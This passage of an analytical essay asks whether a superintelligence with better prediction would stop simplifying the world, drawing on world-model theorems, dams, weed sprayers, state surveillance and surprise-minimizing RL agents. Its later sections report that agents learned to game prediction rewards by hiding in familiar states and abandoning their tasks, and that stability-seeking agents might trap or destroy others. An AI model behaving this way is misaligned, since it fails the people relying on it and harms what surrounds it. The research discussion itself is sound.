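The method is to offer the agent a series of bets. Suppose a stiff door opens on 70% of pushes. The agent has to push it ten times and choose between two goals, having it open at most k times or having it open more than k times. A perfect agent chooses "more than k" when k is 6 or less, and "at most k" when k is 7 or more. An observer can infer from this switching point that the door opens about 70% of the time, without inspecting the agent's workings.

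For a perfect agent and a probability of one half, the maximum error is 0.1 if the agent can handle goals with 51 steps, and 0.01 with 5,001 steps. Goals with more steps therefore require a more accurate model. For an event with a probability of 0.001 and goals with 51 steps, the maximum error is about 0.006, six times the probability, so an agent can be very capable at goals of that length and still estimate poorly how often a rare event happens.

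Richens and colleagues tested a version of their method in a random simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The reconstructed model was still accurate on average, and it improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

They also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action does not need such a model. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, connects this result with the weakness in Conant and Ashby's theorem, since a constant response may be enough for immediate control but fail when the task takes several coordinated steps.

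Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that randomize and to partly observable environments. Nayebi assumes only that the agent does well on average. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that are not told which task they face, so whatever they know about the world has to be in their memory.

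*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment, and Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. An agent whose goals never involve meadows may have no model of the insects there, and would then not notice what it lost by clearing the meadows.

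These results strengthen the case that a superintelligence would be good at prediction, because anything able to pursue many long-term goals must already have a detailed model of whatever those goals involve. They also suggest that it would struggle in environments it can't feasibly learn to model. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent in such an environment has no guarantee of succeeding at long tasks and will have to learn some things as it goes. The agent might also have an incentive to make the environment easier to model, a possibility they don't discuss.

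The proof excludes the most drastic simplifications, those that can't be reversed, because it assumes that the environment's rules never change and that the agent can get from any state to any other. A roof fits this assumption if the town can take it down again, but the extinction of a species does not. The assumption also suggests a reason to avoid irreversible changes, since each one puts some goals permanently out of reach. That reason applies to an agent that wants to stay able to pursue any goal, but not to one with a single fixed goal.

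### Why both sides can cite the theorem

Conant and Ashby take the system, its probabilities and the table of outcomes as given, and ask only how a regulator should respond, not whether to change the system. Someone who favours prediction can point to the regulator with four responses, which keeps the outcome perfectly steady and leaves the system alone. Someone who favours suppression can reply that a constant response gets the same result once the system can't leave state 2.

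Conant and Ashby use "simplest" in the theorem only to mean free of unnecessary randomness. Neither regulator randomizes, so the word doesn't favour the constant response. Preferring the smaller model requires the further assumption that models take substantial resources to build or run. Sotala's argument relies on the same assumption, and abundant computing weakens it. The theorem also leaves out the resources needed to confine the system in the first place.

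The answer can depend on what counts as an outcome. If the regulator cares only about (s + r) mod 4, it doesn't need to change the system. If it also wants the system's state to be steady, the total entropy can't fall below the system's own 2 bits unless the regulator suppresses the system's variety. An agent that wanted the whole world to have low entropy would therefore, because of that goal alone, have to suppress variety however well it could predict.

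Conant and Ashby add that if the system's probabilities drift slowly, the regulator's model has to change with them. Stopping the drift would save the regulator from relearning. But a regulator that remakes its surroundings will need a new model of them, as Sotala recognized.

A small model is also less useful when suppression fails. If the system moves from state 2 to state 3, a regulator that can only give response 2 will produce outcome 1 instead of 0. A regulator that has kept all four responses, and can still detect the state, will give response 1 and keep the outcome at 0.

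## What people and machines have done when prediction improved

Dam operators, farmers, engineers and governments have gained better information in recent decades. Many were already suppressing variety, so what they did next is a partial test of whether better prediction makes a controller simplify less. AI researchers have run a more artificial test by training agents with rewards for keeping their surroundings unsurprising. To interpret each case, we need to know what became more predictable, whether suppression fell, and what variety was left.

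### Reservoirs run on forecasts

Lake Mendocino, a reservoir near the headwaters of the Russian River in northern California, needs empty space in winter to catch floods, but farms, households and fish need its water in the dry months. The official manual settles this conflict with a "guide curve", a schedule for storing and releasing water based on past weather, according to the *Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment* from CW3E, a weather research centre in San Diego. According to Russian River Flood Control's *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*, the manual dates from 1986, and its last update, in 2011, made no use of modern forecasts. The operators therefore made room for storms whether or not any were coming.

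Delaney (2019) describes a way to use forecasts instead:

1. Take a set of forecasts of the water flowing into the reservoir over the next 15 days.
2. Calculate how full the reservoir would become under each forecast.
3. Estimate the risk that it will hold more than 111,000 acre-feet, its normal maximum. (An acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres.)
4. Plan releases that reduce this risk without adding to floods downstream.

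If only one forecast in fifty contains a dangerous storm, the operators can keep the water and look again tomorrow.

In the programme's first season, officials said the reservoir held about 8,000 acre-feet more than it otherwise would have, according to the Petaluma Argus-Courier's *Lake Mendocino gets more water under new dam operating rules*. Jasperse (2022) reports a gain of 19% for the 2020 water year, when only about 38% of the usual rain and snow fell. The paper also compares four forecast-based rules, which store 15% to 27% more water than the old rule and give salmon suitable flows on more days. The proposed new manual would let operators store up to 11,650 acre-feet, depending on five-day forecasts, in space that the old manual kept empty for floods.

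Forecasts thus replaced part of a blanket rule, but the dam stayed. A dam makes a river less varied by evening out its floods and droughts, and this one now does so more effectively because it stores more winter rain for the summer. Ralph, James and colleagues (2025), in *Yuba-Feather Final Viability Assessment*, consider using forecasts at two other Californian reservoirs to release water before a storm and make temporary room for the flood. There too, better prediction would help dams even out the flow of water.

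### Sprayers that look for weeds

Farmers usually spray herbicide over a whole field, including the parts with no weeds. John Deere's See & Spray system uses cameras and machine learning to find weeds as the sprayer passes, and opens the nozzles only where it finds them. Its foresight is very short, since it detects each weed just before it has to act.

See & Spray cut herbicide use by 43–59% in a three-year trial on Arkansas soybeans, according to *Precision agriculture research measures effectiveness of See & Spray technology* (Lovett, 2025). A Deere manager quoted by Iowa Agribusiness Radio Network (2025) put the reduction for customers at about 50% in 2025, despite a wet spring that brought more weeds.

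The saving depends on the machine's sensitivity setting. At a low setting, it uses less herbicide but misses more weeds, and the survivors drop seeds. Lovett reports that at the low setting, the number of weed seeds in the soil grew by 280% a year, nearly quadrupling. In the Soybean Research & Information Network's *Targeted spray technology tradeoffs and patterns*, the researcher John Wallace says that trials in Pennsylvania used the lowest setting, despite this risk, to save as much herbicide as possible. A farmer who relies on imperfect detection may have to suppress more weeds later.

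Some blanket spraying also remains. The Weed Science Society of America's *Smart Sprayer Study Confirms AI’s Cost-Cutting Capabilities* (2026) describes a programme that works well with ordinary tanks. The farmer treats the soil at planting with a herbicide that stays active for some time, and later sprays individual weeds. Every treatment in the two-year trial *Comparing herbicide application methods with See & Spray™ technology in soybean* included such a herbicide before the crop came up. Cameras can't find weeds that have yet to sprout, so the farmer has to act before the information exists, as with cooling the sea ahead of a hurricane.

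Targeted spraying may also increase yields. Robotics & Automation News (2025) reports that in trials in seven states, soybeans under targeted spraying yielded an average of two bushels an acre more than under blanket spraying, because less herbicide reached the crop. John Deere commissioned the trials, so the figure needs some caution. If the figure is right, farmers would have a reason to stop blanket spraying even if herbicide were free.

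But the field still contains a single crop. The farmer wants only soybeans, and a better camera helps find the last few weeds. The soil and the crop receive less herbicide, while the plants in the field become, if anything, more uniform.

### Environments built around machines

Engineers have often made up for a machine's limited abilities by changing its surroundings. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this "enveloping". Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which discusses Floridi's work, gives the example of a dishwasher. It cleans plates without the skill of a person at a sink because it works inside a closed box designed for the purpose. In the Financial Times' *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, Floridi makes the same point about industrial robots. Manufacturers build artificial environments around them instead of sending them out into the world to build cars.

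This suggests that a more capable machine would need less of an envelope. For example, a robot that could cope with any kitchen would not need a special one. Yet Floridi (2013) describes enveloping as a cumulative trend, with ever more sensors, satellites, connected devices and radio tags. Both can be true because many of these additions make the world easier for machines to read without making it less varied. A warehouse robot can use a radio tag to identify what is in a parcel without any change to the contents, whereas a rule that all parcels must be the same size would reduce variety.

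Driverless cars show a similar shift. In 1997, researchers in San Diego demonstrated cars that steered by following magnets buried in the road. The driverless taxis of the 2020s drive on ordinary streets, which is a clear fall in suppression, but they still use other aids. Waymo, which runs such taxis in several American cities, maps an area in detail before carrying passengers there. Tesla relies on cameras instead of detailed maps, but when it began a taxi service in Austin in 2025, it too kept the cars to one part of the city.

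Neither maps nor boundaries make the streets less varied. A map gives the car more information, and a boundary keeps it away from places where it might have trouble, as Kirsh's beaver avoids a difficult stream. The boundaries are also poor evidence of how well the cars can predict, since a company needs permits, depots and insurance wherever it operates. Driverless cars also depend on the lanes, signs and traffic lights that cities had long ago introduced to simplify the streets for human drivers.

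### States that learn more about their citizens

*Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James Scott, is the best-known account of simplification by governments. It argues that states remade societies to make them "legible", meaning easy for officials to count, tax and direct. They imposed permanent surnames, standard measures and simple maps of who owned what. In one of Scott's main examples, German foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single kind of tree so they could calculate the timber from a table. The first planting did well, but later ones suffered, partly because the undergrowth and dead wood that had kept the soil healthy were gone.

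If officials simplified because they knew too little, better information should let them stop. A forester with good satellite images could estimate the timber in a mixed forest. But trees planted in rows are also easier to harvest, so foresters had reasons to plant them that way besides making the timber easier to measure.

A government that can't identify its opponents may punish whole districts, while one with good information can target individuals. In *Repression Technology*, Gohdes (2020) argues that the Syrian government used internet access to monitor people's communications and choose its targets, and that it lost this information and used more untargeted violence where it restricted access. Gohdes (2014) had earlier estimated that one killing in four was targeted in provinces with full internet access, compared with less than one in ten in provinces with none.

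A larger targeted share of killings doesn't mean fewer deaths. If a government commits 100 targeted killings and 900 untargeted ones, the targeted share is 10%. That share could rise to 25% with 250 targeted and 750 untargeted killings, which keeps the total at 1,000, or with 300 targeted and 900 untargeted killings, which raises the total to 1,200. The comparison between provinces has another weakness, because a government may cut off the internet in the places it is about to attack.

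Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, studied how the amount of repression in China changed. In Xu's theory, a dictatorship can prevent protests either by arresting likely organizers or by keeping everyone else content with welfare and public services. For example, a town might have 1,000 discontented people, 20 of whom would organize a protest if others joined in. If officials can't tell who the 20 are, they can provide adequate benefits to everyone at 100 per person, or 100,000 in total, which is cheaper than jailing everyone at 1,000 per person, or a million in total. Once surveillance identifies the 20, officials can jail just them for 20,000 and cut the benefits.

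To test this, Xu used the gradual introduction of the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system. Its first phase linked databases of residents to identity checks at hotels, stations and internet cafés. A later phase added street cameras. Xu compared changes in counties that had the system with changes in those that didn't yet have it, so fixed differences between counties don't affect the comparison.

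| Outcome | Estimated effect of surveillance |
|---|---|
| Spending on police, prosecutors and courts | 3.6–11.6% higher |
| Political prisoners | About 0.1 more per county each year, against an average of 0.13 |
| Hospital beds | 2.4% fewer |
| Grain production, a sign of farm support | 4.7% lower |

Welfare spending also grew more slowly in counties with surveillance. The spending figures come from the first phase, and the other results come from the cameras. The prisoner result held when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where arrests are most common, though one of the two estimates fell by half.

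So better information went with more repression in total, and it mostly replaced welfare. The evidence has gaps, because police budgets also pay for fighting ordinary crime and the list of prisoners is incomplete. By 2017 the two groups of counties had similar numbers of political prisoners again. Xu suggests that officials may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide.

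The Syrian and Chinese findings can both be right, because the effect depends on what the government would otherwise have done. Xu notes that stable dictatorships rarely use mass violence, so they have little of it to give up. A government that does use it might do less harm overall with better information. Xu cites research on communist Bulgaria, where surveillance and targeted repression replaced mass repression as the security service learned more about individuals. In both situations, though, the government used its information to suppress political opposition. People it had no interest in may have been safer, but arresting likely organizers before they can act leaves less room for dissent.

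### Agents rewarded for low surprise

In 2019, researchers built AI agents with a direct preference for familiar surroundings. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns to repeat those that earn rewards. The reward for reaching a state s was

log p(s)

where p(s) is the probability that a simple model gives to s, based on the states the agent has already visited in that run. With logarithms to base 2, a state that the model expects half the time earns −1, while one it expects one time in a thousand earns about −10.

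Rewarding agents for minimizing surprise was enough to produce some complicated behaviour. Agents learned to play Tetris almost perfectly and to dodge fireballs in the video game Doom, and a simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff. In one maze, an agent that also received a reward for exploring planned ahead, going through unfamiliar doors to reach a room its pursuers couldn't enter. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) later added a little of the surprise-minimizing reward to a program for managing energy demand, and energy use became steadier.

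SMiRL's reward favours sameness rather than predictability. If a traffic light alternates strictly between red and green, an observer can forecast every change. But each colour appears half the time, so SMiRL's model gives it a probability of one half and the agent receives a reward of −1 at every step. If the light stuck on red, the reward would rise towards zero. Better forecasting would not remove this agent's reason to break the light. When Berseth and colleagues gave some agents a better way of representing what they saw, those agents learned to stabilize their surroundings faster.

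In *Information is Power* (2021), Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues separated the two preferences more carefully. In one experiment, an agent could see only a small area around itself. One room was empty, and another contained moving dots that the agent could stop permanently by tagging them.

| What the agent was rewarded for | What it tended to do |
|---|---|
| Seeing familiar things, as in SMiRL | Hide in the empty room |
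| Gaining information about the current state | Find the dots and watch them |
| Keeping its beliefs about the state much the same over time | Find the dots and stop them |

Rhinehart and colleagues also considered an agent rewarded only for being certain of the current state. In principle, changes it can predict don't lower its reward, so better prediction would remove its incentive to interfere. But when they tested it in Doom, it shot some of the monsters, which move partly at random and so can't be fully predicted.

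They warned that an agent that prefers stable beliefs might trap or disable other robots to remove its uncertainty about them. It might also learn to "trap or destroy" living things unless it expected cooperation to reduce its uncertainty more.

Surprise-minimizing agents often withdraw from the world instead of changing it. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, found that one such agent caught butterflies that moved at random, but stood still in a maze where nothing else moved. They built a second agent that could switch between seeking and avoiding surprise, based on whichever had the larger effect on its surroundings. It learned to explore the maze and, on a large map, to catch the butterflies.

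A much more capable predictor can fail in the same way. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) trained language models of three sizes to do household tasks in a text-based simulation. Each model received a reward for finishing the task and a small additional reward for improving its predictions of what it would observe next. All three ended up predicting almost perfectly but completing almost none of the tasks, because they stayed in familiar situations until time ran out.

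The cause was largely a detail of the training method, which compares several attempts at the same task and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. Suppose four attempts all fail and earn prediction rewards of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. After the method subtracts the average and divides, the scores are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Rewards ten times smaller would give the same scores, so when every attempt fails, even a tiny reward for prediction can dominate training. When Wang removed the division, the middle-sized model went back to completing about half the tasks, no better than a model trained the same way without any reward for prediction.

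Wang's experiment comes closest to testing whether a stronger predictor is less inclined to simplify its surroundings. Models of all three sizes stopped completing tasks, the smallest after 30 training steps, the middle one after 85 and the largest after 65. Wang suggests that the largest stopped sooner than the middle one because it learned everything faster, including how to be predictable. However, all three were small by current standards, and the training rewarded them for being predictable. An agent that wants accurate predictions only as a means to another goal would hinder that goal if it stayed in a corner to make its surroundings predictable.

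### How far the cases carry over

In the human cases, better information mostly reduced blanket treatment without making controllers accept more variation in what they cared about. We would expect this, given the gap in value between foresight and control. A farmer who knows where every weed is still prefers a field without weeds. Better information benefits the variety that the controller has no wish to remove, such as the crop plants that herbicide used to injure. How much of the world a superintelligence would spare in this way depends on how much of the world interferes with its goals.

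Information was rarely the only change. A camera would do little for a farmer whose sprayer couldn't open its nozzles separately, so the herbicide savings come from more precise spraying as well as better detection. People also tend to adopt forecasting where it is likely to work and to write about it when it does, which makes successes easier to find than failures.

The controllers were far weaker than a superintelligence too. They had forecasts for a few days ahead or cameras that recognized weeds, and they couldn't easily remake a river or a city. For a superintelligence, suppression might become easier as fast as prediction does, in which case the cost model gives no general reason to expect it to simplify the world less. Most of the human controllers also answered to regulators, customers or courts. The Chinese police answered to fewer people outside the government, and in their case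 better information coincided with more repression.

The largest difference may be the starting point. The dam, the single-crop field and the marked road all existed before prediction improved, and people had already paid for them. These cases can therefore show whether better prediction leads people to relax or undo a simplification, but they provide little evidence about whether it would have prevented one. An agent that came to an undammed Russian River with good 15-day forecasts might build a smaller dam, no dam, or the same dam and run it better.
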